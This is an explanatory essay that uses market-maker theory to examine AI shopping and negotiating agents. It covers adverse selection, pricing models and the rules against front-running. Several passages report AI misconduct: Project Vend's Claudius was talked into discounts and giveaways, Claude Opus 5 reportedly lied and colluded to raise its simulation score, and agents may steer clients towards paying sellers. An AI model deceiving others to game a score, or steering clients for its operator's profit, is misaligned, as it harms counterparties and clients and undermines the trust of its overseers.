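# Market makers as a model for AI systems that profit by serving other agents

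## What market makers do, and why AI agents are compared with them

A market maker is a trader that stands ready to buy and sell for its own account at prices it quotes. Banks and specialised trading firms make markets in shares, bonds and currencies, and a used-car dealer does much the same with cars. Market makers are one kind of intermediary, a party that stands between two others in a trade and earns something from it. Those an intermediary serves are its clients. Technology companies have recently begun to use AI agents as intermediaries that search, bargain and pay on people's behalf, and the companies hope to make money from this. Financial markets have long had intermediaries that know more than their clients, and dealing with them has produced a good deal of theory and law. Studying market makers may therefore suggest ways to keep AI agents honest.

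Suppose a woman wants to sell 100 shares at 10:00 a.m. The next buyer will arrive at 10:05, but she doesn't know that and doesn't want to wait. A market maker offers to buy shares at $19.95, its bid, and to sell them at $20.05, its ask. She sells at the bid and receives $1,995. Five minutes later, the buyer buys the 100 shares at the ask for $2,005. The difference between the bid and the ask, ten cents a share, is called the spread. On these two trades, the market maker earned the full spread, for a total of $10.

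If the buyer and seller had met directly, they might have settled on $20.00, so each of them paid $5 to avoid having to find the other. The market maker took a risk by owning the 100 shares for five minutes. If bad news had come out at 10:03 and pushed both quotes down by 20 cents, it would have sold at $19.85 and lost $10. It gives the seller cash because it expects to profit from the trade, and it makes a living by doing this thousands of times.

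In everyday speech the words for such people blur, but it matters who owns the goods, who sets the price and who pays.

| | Who owns the goods in between | Who sets the price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | The market maker | The market maker, in its quotes | Both sides, through the spread |
| Broker, such as an estate agent | Nobody: they pass straight from seller to buyer | Buyer and seller | The client, through a commission; sometimes the other side |
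| Adviser | Nobody | Buyer and seller | The client, through a fee; sometimes a seller whose product the adviser recommends |

A market maker loses its own money when it misjudges a price, whereas a broker that arranges a poor deal still collects the commission and the client bears the loss. But a market maker takes the opposite side of every trade its client makes, so the client pays for each extra cent of spread. A broker can, at least in principle, want what the client wants.

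### AI intermediaries in late 2026

An AI intermediary is an AI system that finds, recommends, negotiates or carries out transactions for a client. In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain demand for these systems as one would explain demand for estate agents. People want what the agent gets them, such as a gas grill, rather than the agent's work itself. They delegate because their own time is worth more than the agent's, because the agent is better at the job, or because they want to stay anonymous. The economists expect agents to catch on first where people already hire human intermediaries, such as in buying a house or looking for a job. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who deal every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could close much of that gap in experience.

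Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent named Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse can book travel and fill in forms for its users, and Meta says it can also "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that six weeks later more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

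On 13 November, OpenAI gave its personal agents, called dots, a way to pay for purchases, which it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total and approves them with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), users buy directly from businesses, which control pricing, delivery and returns. This makes a dot a broker, since OpenAI never owns the goods or sets their prices.

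In the autumn of 2026, the card company Visa tested 22 shopping agents, sending each on 15 trips to buy a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the TV had to work for games. Use is also still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days of 2025, Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Stripe's head of economic research replied, fairly, that the technology was three months old. Wahba also reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at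 least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction. For now, AI mostly advises shoppers, who still make the purchase themselves.

Agents have also begun to deal with other agents. *The Agentic Economy*, a Microsoft Research paper by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), describes a future in which every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. Most products the paper surveyed did not work this way. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie each served one company's customers and could not communicate with outside agents. More general agents clicked through websites built for people, and sites funded by advertising may well block them. The paper predicts that both designs will give way to agents that negotiate with each other directly, and that most of the economic consequences will depend on which agents are allowed to communicate with each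 other.

One possibility is what the paper calls a walled garden, in which a large company gives the assistant away free and decides which businesses it may deal with, much as the owner of an app store does. The company can keep out fraudsters and insure clients against mistakes, but it can also take a large share of the profit. The alternative is an open web of agents, where any agent may deal with any other and a dissatisfied client can leave easily, but somebody has to build common standards and a way to tell honest agents from dishonest ones. There were signs of both in the autumn of 2026. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a shared standard, the Personal Agent Protocol. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocked Muse from its site (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*).

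Rothschild and colleagues grant that agents able to find each other could in principle do without today's platforms, but they add that people would still want the platforms' services of vetting sellers and settling disputes. The trade at 10:00 suggests another reason intermediaries may still be needed. Better search would not have helped the woman with the shares, because her buyer had not yet arrived and somebody had to own the shares for the five minutes in between.

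An AI agent does not get tired or bored, so it can run many negotiations at once and start haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead, as Shahidi and colleagues suggest. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall an old result from bargaining theory that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. Clients might be able to choose almost any degree of stubbornness in a software negotiator, a much wider choice than human negotiators offer. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, deals that would have benefited both may fall through.

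### How they earn money

The simplest arrangement is a subscription. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI opened the Wallet first to American Pro subscribers. It takes no cut of purchases initially but may later, according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). Under a flat fee, OpenAI earns the same whichever product the agent buys, so it has no reason to favour the more expensive one. But it does have a reason to save on computing, because each extra search costs money and subscribers can hardly tell how thoroughly the agent looked.

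Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, while consumers will pay only for heavier use or more advanced models. Osmonbekov points out that this arrangement also gives Meta influence over which sellers people discover. If some sellers pay more than others, Meta will have a motive for steering, which means moving clients towards the option that pays the intermediary more.

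Advertising is the older way for sellers to pay, and it brought Meta $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the company has promised to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising business. It is unclear whether advertising in its present form would work on agents. Sellers pay for people's attention because a person can look at only a few dozen products. An assistant can look at millions, and Rothschild and colleagues expect sellers to pay instead for a better place in the algorithm that matches assistants with businesses, at least where a few companies control the matching. A client would find that payment harder to spot than a banner ad.

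The retailers' own assistants help them earn a markup on resale. Amazon and Walmart buy much of what they sell and set the price themselves, which makes them more like market makers than OpenAI or Meta are, though both retailers also take a commission from outside sellers they host. According to Wahba, the consulting firm Kearney credited Amazon's assistant with $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, and Walmart reported that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. Neither figure shows that the shoppers were better off, and Walmart's may show only that people who already spend more are more likely to use Sparky.

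The way AI agents charge may change. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents in high-stakes deals often charge a percentage, because good agents are scarce and a share of the proceeds motivates them to work hard. Software is easy to copy and doesn't have to be motivated, which should push prices down unless better results require much more computing. The researchers expect free agents with advertising, agents bundled with a phone or delivery service, and tiered subscriptions. Meta's plan is closer to an estate agent's commission, but the other side of the deal would pay it.

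### The claim to test

The comparison with market makers rests on a testable claim that a self-interested intermediary can serve others well if its profit depends on their coming back to trade. Muse illustrates why this is plausible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps and that he expects Muse to bring in more. If sellers paid a 5% fee and the average purchase were $200, Meta would earn $10 per purchase and need thirty purchases to make $300. A user who felt cheated on the fourth purchase and left would cost Meta most of that revenue.

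Users can punish bad service by taking their business elsewhere only if they notice it and have an alternative. A user could be satisfied with thirty purchases and still have paid $5 too much for each.

*AI safety via market making* proposes a way to train AI systems to give true answers. One model, the "market maker", predicts what a person will come to believe about a question, and a second model looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. The proposal involves no buying or selling and is unrelated to the claim above.

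It is also unclear who is supposed to respond to the incentive. A trader at a bank may get a bonus for quoting good prices, but an AI agent gets no bonus and would have no use for one. The company takes the profit, and it can pass the incentive on only through how it trains and instructs the agent. Hadfield and Koh liken this to writing a contract that cannot cover every case, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The company may want the agent to favour sellers that pay it, and the agent may do so. Or the company may want to serve its clients, but the agent may have learned something else in training. Someone who ends up with the wrong TV cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the agent was simply bad at shopping, like many of those in Visa's test.

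The problem gets worse when many people use the same agent, because their mistakes are no longer independent. When many shoppers make independent mistakes, the errors largely cancel and prices still reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh point out that this breaks down when agents all lean the same way, for instance towards one marketplace, or when an outsider learns how to manipulate them.

### Who knows more

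Much of the trouble between intermediaries and clients comes from an information edge, which is knowledge relevant to a trade that only one side has. Sometimes that side is the client. The woman at 10:00 may be selling because she has just learned that the company will announce a loss, so the market maker has bought shares that will soon be worth less. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of people who know more to accept the offers that lose money for whoever made them. An AI company that set its own prices would face the same problem. If it offered to handle any insurance claim for $50, the people with the most complicated claims would sign up first.

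At other times the market maker knows more than its client. A market maker that watches orders come in all day may have good reason to think the price will rise by noon, and it can buy the woman's shares at $19.95 without telling her. Careful pricing protects market makers from better-informed clients but does not protect her, so she needs rules or competing market makers that would offer her a higher price.

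AI intermediaries have an edge of this kind that few human ones have had, because clients tell them so much. To bargain well over a sofa, an agent needs to know its client's reservation price, which is the most the client would pay. The shop would like to know it too. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to share such information with agents they trust. In their view, firms that learn more about each customer can set personal prices, but an agent may also withhold information to get its client a better price. The client will find it hard to check which has happened, because the client's agent and the shop's agent settle the price between themselves.

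## How a market maker prices trades with people who know more

The market maker can't tell whether the woman who sold 100 shares at 10:00 needed money for a new roof or had heard bad news about the company. Asking her wouldn't help, because a seller with bad news would also say she needed the money for something else. The market maker has to quote both kinds of seller the same price and still make a profit overall.

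In 1971 Jack Treynor, then editor of the *Financial Analysts Journal*, explained how a market maker can stay in business while trading with people who know more. He published the article as "Walter Bagehot", after a nineteenth-century editor of *The Economist*. As the economist Richard Roll recalls in the American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017), Treynor saw that a market maker loses money to informed investors and makes it back from people who simply need to buy or sell. It earns this money through the spread. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022) lists a third group from the article, noise traders, who wrongly believe they have special information. The market maker profits from them as well.

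In *The Only Game in Town*, Treynor (1995, reprint) argues that people keep trading, even though it rarely improves their results, because they confuse gains from the market with gains from trading. When the whole market rises, even people who trade badly get richer, so they may not notice what the trading cost them. Others forget the spread when they reason that a random trade is as likely to win as to lose, so any information should put the odds in their favor. Someone who buys at $20.05 and can sell at $19.95 needs information worth ten cents a share to break even.

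Ordinary investors face adverse selection too. Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, observes that the person on the other side of a trade comes from the small fraction of investors with a reason to trade that day, though traders picture a random investor. Treynor thought trading against this group cost traders far more than commissions and taxes. A market maker trades with such people all day, so it has to build the cost into its prices.

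### Working out the bid and the ask

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, turned Treynor's argument into a mathematical model. A spread still appears in the model, even though they removed every other reason for one. The market maker has no costs and doesn't mind risk, and competition holds its expected profit at zero.

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90 once the company publishes its results. One trader in five already knows which. The rest don't, and are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the results. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one share each, and the market maker cannot tell which of them know the value.

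If no traders were informed, the fair price would be $100. Suppose one trader in five is informed and the market maker still quotes $100 to everyone. It would lose $10 on each trade with an informed trader and break even on average with the rest, for an average loss of $2 per trade.

To find a better ask, the market maker has to work out what a purchase would reveal. Imagine 100 traders arriving when the share is really worth $110. All 20 informed traders buy, and so do 40 of the other 80, which makes 60 buyers. If the share is really worth $90, the informed traders all sell and only the 40 uninformed buyers remain. Both values were equally likely at the start, so once somebody buys, the chance that the share is worth $110 rises to 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. The expected value is now

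0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102.

That is the ask. By the same reasoning a sale lowers the expected value to $98, which is the bid.

At these prices, the market maker breaks even on average. An informed trader gains $8, either by buying a share worth $110 for $102 or by selling one worth $90 for $98. An uninformed trader pays $2 more or receives $2 less than the share's expected value of $100. Per trade, the market maker expects to lose 0.2 × $8 = $1.60 to informed traders and gain 0.8 × $2 = $1.60 from uninformed traders.

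Glosten and Milgrom describe the ask as a price the market maker will not regret, because it already accounts for what the market maker will believe after someone buys at that price. If the market maker asked $103, it would expect a profit, but a rival could take the business by asking $102.50. If it asked $101, it would lose money on average.

Uninformed traders pay $2 each although nobody has cheated them, and the market maker keeps none of it. A wide spread is therefore poor evidence that an intermediary is greedy, because the intermediary may only be facing other clients who know more than it does.

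### How the quotes move

After the first purchase, the market maker believes there is a 60% chance that the value is $110, and it repeats the calculation from there. Every purchase multiplies the odds of the high value by 60/40, or 1.5, and every sale divides them by 1.5. A purchase followed by a sale therefore returns the quotes to their starting levels.

| Purchases minus sales | Chance that the share is worth $110 | Bid | Ask | Spread |
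|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $98.00 | $102.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 | 60% | $100.00 | $103.85 | $3.85 |
| 2 | 69% | $102.00 | $105.43 | $3.43 |
| 3 | 77% | $103.85 | $106.70 | $2.85 |
| 10 | 98% | $109.49 | $109.77 | $0.28 |

The market maker never learns which traders were informed, but it can infer what they knew from the balance of purchases and sales. If the share is really worth $110, 60% of orders are purchases, so purchases outnumber sales by about one for every five trades. It takes around 50 trades to reach the last row. By then the informed traders' information is worth almost nothing, and the spread is close to zero.

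Halving the informed share to 10% halves the opening spread to $2. But each order now carries less information, so the market maker needs about 200 trades to become equally sure. Glosten and Milgrom find that when informed traders are few, doubling their share roughly doubles the spread but cuts the time it lasts to about a quarter.

An uninformed trader can't profit from watching the trades. After the first purchase at $102, the next trade has a 52% chance of being at $103.85 and a 48% chance of being at $100, so its expected price is still $102.

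### When trade stops

So far, uninformed traders have traded at any price. Suppose instead that each of them values trading today at $3 and will not trade if it costs more. If *a* is the share of traders who are informed, the opening ask in this example is $100 + $10 × *a*. When *a* is 30%, the ask is $103, which is the most the uninformed will pay.

If 31% of traders are informed, the market maker would have to raise its ask to $103.10, and every uninformed buyer would leave. The only remaining buyers would be those who know the share is worth $110. If the market maker kept its ask at $103, the uninformed would stay, but it would lose 0.31 × $7 = $2.17 to the informed and gain only 0.69 × $3 = $2.07 from the rest, an average loss of ten cents a trade. Sellers leave for the same reason. No ask below $110 or bid above $90 breaks even, so trade stops, even though most people in the market would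 have paid $3 to trade.

A closed market also tends to stay closed, because the market maker learns from orders and no longer receives any. It has no reason to narrow its quotes until the company publishes its results or the informed traders leave.

In Glosten and Milgrom's example, the uninformed differ in how badly they want to trade, and the market can close on one side only. When 30% of traders are informed, the market maker may find no ask that avoids an expected loss but still be able to quote a bid, because some owners will sell at almost any price. If the uninformed had to trade at any price, the market would never close, because the market maker could always raise its ask until uninformed buyers covered its losses.

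Glosten and Milgrom call the breakdown identical to the "lemons" problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a lemon, or bad car, and buyers don't. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most $7,000, and at that price the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer $4,000. In both markets the people who stay are worse to trade with than those who leave, although the people who leave the car market are well informed and those who leave the share market are not.

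Competition made the share market more fragile here because it forced the market maker to break even on every trade. A market maker with some protection from rivals could accept the ten-cent loss at the start, learn from the early orders what informed traders know, and earn the money back later when the risk had fallen. Glosten and Milgrom suggest giving a market maker some monopoly power while capping its spread, and note that some exchanges had similar rules. Requiring any intermediary to break even on every transaction can shut out clients it could afford to serve over a longer period.

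### Large orders

A trader who knows that a share is worth $110 would rather buy a thousand than one. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, models a single insider who chooses how much to trade, alongside noise traders who buy and sell random amounts. The market makers see only the total. They set the price by a simple rule:

price = starting price + λ × (shares bought minus shares sold).

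Lambda (λ) is how far one extra share moves the price. Kyle (2023), in *Market Microstructure Invariance*, gives it as half of σ_F / σ_U. Here σ_F is the standard deviation of the share's value (roughly, how much it typically differs from the starting price), and σ_U is the standard deviation of noise traders' net orders.

If those are $10 and 1,000 shares, λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows that a $100 share is worth $110 earns the most by buying 1,000 shares. That raises the price to $105 on average, so the insider makes $5 a share, or $5,000. Buying 2,000 would raise the price to $110 on average and leave no profit. The insider therefore holds back, and on average the price moves only halfway to the share's true value.

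The insider's profit comes from the noise traders, and the market makers break even. The noise traders' orders also hide the insider's. If noise traders traded twice as much, λ would halve, the insider could buy 2,000 shares while raising the price by the same $5, and its profit would double. With many rounds of trading instead of one, the insider spreads out its purchases, and by the end the price reflects everything the insider knew.

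Kyle has since criticised his own model. Noise traders could halve their losses by spreading their orders over even a very short time, and the line between market makers and other traders matters less on modern platforms where anyone can trade with anyone. The link between size and price is still useful to a dealer, who should quote a different price to someone who wants many units at today's price than to someone who wants one.

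### How much of the spread is profit

A client who pays a wide spread would like to know whether the money went to better-informed traders or to the market maker. In share markets, one can estimate this from how the price moved after the trade.

The woman sold at $19.95 when the midpoint between bid and ask was $20.00, so immediate sale cost her five cents a share. Suppose that five minutes later the midpoint has fallen to $19.97. The market maker has lost three of its five cents to the fall in price, and this loss is the cost of adverse selection. The remaining two cents are its realised profit, from which it must pay for staff and computers. A single trade is weak evidence because the price may have moved for an unrelated reason, so analysts average over thousands. They also have to choose how long to wait before measuring the midpoint again. After ten seconds the bad news may not have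 reached the price, and after a day other news will have obscured its effect.

Competing market makers widen the spread to recover their losses to informed traders. Glosten and Harris (1988) call this extra width the "adverse-selection component" in *Components of the bid/ask spread*. In the example with $110 and $90, it makes up the whole spread. The market maker sells at $102 and then values the share at $102, so its realised profit is zero.

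Glosten and Milgrom offer another way to separate the two, which needs only the list of trade prices. If a spread merely covers the market maker's costs, prices bounce: a purchase at the ask and then a sale at the bid make the price go up and come back down. If the spread comes from adverse selection, each purchase raises the market maker's estimate for good, and nothing makes the price fall back. Write Ψ for the part of the spread due to adverse selection and *c* for the market maker's own cost per trade. When buyers and sellers are equally likely, the covariance between one price change and the next is

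−*c*Ψ/2 − *c*².

This is zero when *c* is zero, and −1.25 when Ψ is $4 and *c* is 50 cents. A strong tendency for prices to bounce back suggests that clients are paying for the market maker's costs or profit.

Trading volume is another clue to whether a spread covers fixed costs or comes from adverse selection. If a market trades a hundred times as much, a spread that covers fixed costs should shrink by a factor of a hundred, while one that comes from adverse selection need only shrink by a factor of ten.

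All these tests depend on a public record of prices, but nobody publishes a midpoint for second-hand sofas or for handling an insurance claim. If an AI company marks such things up by 15% and says it needs the margin to cover difficult customers, its clients have no simple way to check.

### An AI shopkeeper

An AI system that commits itself to a price or a result has the market maker's problem, as with the $50 offer to handle any insurance claim. Suppose nine claims in ten cost the company $40 to handle and the tenth costs $140, for an average of $50. Claimants usually know which kind they have. If those with easy claims would rather fill in the forms themselves than pay $50, only the hard claims arrive, and the company loses $90 on each. To avoid this loss, it needs to ask questions before it quotes a price, or charge more for hard claims.

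In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop with real money in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to it over the chat service Slack and enjoyed trying to outwit it.

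One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, and others soon wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. Anyone could have checked online and seen that the cubes were underpriced. The shop's worth fell most sharply after it bought a large batch of metal cubes. A market maker that quoted prices for a share without ever checking its market price would lose money in the same way.

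Claudius also mostly failed to make up for such losses by profiting from other customers, as Treynor's market maker does. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put a citrus fruit up from $2.50 to $2.95.

Some of Claudius's losses had little to do with information. Employees talked it into discount codes, and it gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days. Customers could get a better price by continuing to ask, even if they knew no more than Claudius about what the goods were worth. Glosten and Milgrom,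 by contrast, assume that a market maker sticks to its quote. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too quick to agree.

### The later phases

The shop did better in its next phase, described in a second *Project Vend* report that Anthropic published in December 2025. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the shop. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which tended to raise its prices and lengthen the waits it promised. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business opened machines in New York and London.

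These procedures gave the shop some of the protection that a spread gives a market maker, and Anthropic counts them among the most important changes. An AI manager called Seymour Cash, which Anthropic installed to impose discipline, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

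The profits may overstate how much the new design helped, because the customers had changed too. Anthropic admits that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. In terms of the worked example, the share of dangerous traders had dropped, so even a careless market maker would have done better.

Staff who kept trying found new openings. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which anyone can look up. One engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed the midpoint, $0.65, for 400 pounds. If onions cost more in January, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would. This quote had no spread, so the shop would break even on average if the engineer knew nothing about onions and lose if the engineer knew something. Another employee pointed out that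 a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract, and Cash called it off.

Anthropic also handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). No spread would have protected a seller that could be persuaded to charge nothing. An AI dealer needs limits that no conversation can change, such as a payment system that rejects any sale below cost.

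The market maker in Glosten and Milgrom's model changes its quotes after every order, so each informed trader makes the next one's trade less profitable. But a company may run thousands of copies of one AI agent, and if the copies don't share what they learn, a customer who finds a mistake in one can exploit it in all the others at the same price.

In simulations, newer models have become much better at business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on the money in its account at the end. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Running a real shop is still harder. The same month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report of a store that had no customers and was losing money fast. Even a dealer that sets its prices well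 can't recover its losses without customers.

### An ignorant dealer has little to hide

Treynor, Glosten and Milgrom, and Kyle are all concerned with a dealer that knows less than some of its customers. Such a dealer rarely has the chance to be dishonest, because it makes no claims about the share and loses its own money when its price is wrong.

Glosten and Milgrom allow their market maker to know things that the public doesn't, but they assume that its rivals know the same things and will undercut it, so the knowledge earns it nothing. A market maker that alone knew the share was worth $110 could leave its bid at $98 and make $12 on each share it bought from uninformed sellers, who would see nothing unusual in the quote. Even rivals with the same knowledge might not prevent this, since pricing algorithms that learn from experience may not undercut each other as Glosten and Milgrom assume.

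A dealer's private information doesn't always harm its clients. In a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, McLoughlin models a market maker that has private information, trades repeatedly with the same market and can charge different clients different prices. Traders end up at least as well off as they would with an uninformed market maker, because they may learn something about the asset's value as they trade. This result depends on the market maker's prices revealing some of what it knows. A shopping agent that has learned its client's reservation price has information about the client rather than the asset, and the client gains nothing when the price reflects it.

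A dealer that is good at avoiding losses is not necessarily honest. In July 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 5 had lied and colluded in a run of Andon Labs' simulation, on its way to becoming what TechCrunch called the best AI capitalist so far. LampLighter (2026) shared the article in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. The simulation scores only the final bank balance, so a lie that brings in money raises the score. Claudius had lost money because it gave in to its customers, while this later model from the same company made money partly by deceiving others.

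## How intermediaries exploit what they know, and the rules against it

An intermediary learns valuable information by doing its job. A broker that receives an order to buy 5,000 shares knows before anyone else that the price will probably rise. Traders therefore treat order flow, the stream of clients' orders, as a source of information. Some have found ways to profit from it at their clients' expense, and regulators have written rules against most of these practices. An AI agent that handles orders will have similar information. Similar rules could bind it only if someone could tell afterwards what it knew and what it did.

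### Trading ahead of a client

Front-running means trading for your own account ahead of a client's order that you know is coming. Suppose a client asks a broker to buy 5,000 shares, and sellers are offering 1,000 shares at $20.05 and another 1,000 at each cent above that. An honest broker buys the cheapest 5,000, and the client pays an average of $20.07 a share, or $100,350 in total.

A dishonest broker first buys the 1,000 shares at $20.05 for itself. The client's order now starts at $20.06 and rises to $20.10, where the broker fills the last 1,000 shares with the ones it just bought. The client pays $100,400, and nothing on its statement looks odd, but the extra $50 equals the broker's profit.

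The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, prohibits this in *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*, last amended in December 2025. A firm holding a client's order to buy may not buy the same share for itself at a price that would satisfy the client. If it does, it must immediately fill the client's order at the same price or better, up to the number of shares it bought. In the example, the broker would have to sell the client its 1,000 shares at $20.05, leaving it no profit. The firm must also have a written method for deciding which orders go first, and apply it consistently.

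Orders from institutions, and any order for at least 10,000 shares worth at least $100,000, get less protection. A firm may trade ahead of them if it has disclosed that it may do so and the client has not opted in to the protection. But the firm is still not free to front-run all of that client's orders, because a separate rule, FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, covers very large trades that are about to happen.

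An AI agent would need a more detailed log than a stockbroker does. A broker learns of an order when it arrives, and a computer records the time. But a client may talk to an AI agent about a concert for weeks before telling it to buy tickets. If the agent's company also resells tickets, it could buy the last ones in the meantime. A log of orders wouldn't reveal the problem, because the company bought the tickets before the client ordered any. The log would also have to record when the agent first learned of the client's interest and which of the company's other systems could read the conversation.

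### Stepping between two clients

Until 2008, the New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a single specialist, a trader who matched clients' orders as a broker and traded for his firm's account as a dealer. He had an "affirmative obligation" to trade for the firm when buyers or sellers were missing and a "negative obligation" to stay out when clients could trade with each other.

Suppose an order to buy 1,000 shares and an order to sell 1,000 arrive together, while the quotes stand at $19.98 and $20.02. The specialist should pair them, perhaps at $20.00. Instead he buys from the seller at $19.98 and sells to the buyer at $20.02, a practice regulators call interpositioning. He makes $40, and each client is $20 worse off than if they had traded at $20.00. Unlike the market maker in the 10:00 trade, which earned its spread by owning the shares for five minutes, he takes no risk, because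 the buyer is already there.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that specialists at all seven firms on the exchange had done this or traded ahead of clients between 1999 and 2003. These trades cost clients more than $158 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005). The firms settled in 2004 without admitting or denying the findings, giving up that sum and paying about $90 million in penalties. Five of them paid $241.8 million of the total (SEC, 2004), and LaBranche paid the most, $63.5 million.

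It was hard for a specialist to step between two clients' orders by accident. Pairing the orders took two keystrokes, while stepping between them took several more, on a screen that highlighted the clients' orders in yellow. Yet when the exchange's investigators asked one firm about 28 such trades, the firm blamed most of them on "inadvertent clerical error". The investigators accepted this explanation without interviewing the specialist.

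The exchange already had rules against the practice, and it used software to look for violations. From 1999 to 2002 the software raised close to 4,000 alerts. Analysts judged that about three quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, but they referred only about 200 for investigation. Until June 2002 they generally checked one randomly chosen day per firm each month.

The software also missed most of the misconduct. It ignored orders that had been on the screen for less than 60 to 90 seconds. For more than a year after shares began trading in cents, it also ignored spreads below 6.25 cents. A specialist who acted quickly or took only a few cents a share therefore set off no alert. Investigators dropped one case because the client had lost only $37. Over four years the exchange's fines for these violations came to about $17,500, roughly one dollar for every $9,000 that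 clients lost.

### Why the prosecutions failed

In April 2005, federal prosecutors charged 15 specialists with fraud, and the SEC (2005) brought its own case against 20. One of them was David Finnerty, who handled the shares of General Electric. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Finnerty* (2008), prosecutors counted 26,283 trades in which he stepped between clients. His firm profited from 95% of them and made $4.5 million, about $170 per trade. It generally paid specialists 15 to 20% of their profits. A clerk testified that Finnerty had whispered to him not to tell the exchange's investigators anything incriminating.

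A jury convicted Finnerty, but the trial judge acquitted him, and the appeals court agreed. Prosecutors had to prove deception, which the appeals court said requires an act that gives the victim a false impression. Finnerty had told his clients nothing. Prosecutors argued that clients knew the exchange's rules and expected him to follow them. The court held that this expectation mattered only if it came from something Finnerty himself had said or done. It wrote that he may have profited unfairly from knowing more, but that "not every instance of financial unfairness constitutes fraudulent activity".

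None of the 15 prosecutions led to a lasting conviction. In *United States v. Hayward* (2008), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions of two more specialists because the evidence against them was much the same. By then prosecutors had dropped charges against seven of the 15 defendants, and two others had been acquitted, according to 6abc's *Court Overturns Convictions of NYSE Specialists* (2008). That August a judge threw out the only two guilty pleas, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges, according to *More specialist firm convictions vacated* (2008).

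The SEC had more success with the exchange's rules. An SEC administrative judge cleared eight specialists of fraud in *In the Matter of David A. Finnerty* (2009), an initial decision open to review by the Commission. But she found that they had broken the exchange's rules, and she barred them from the brokerage business.

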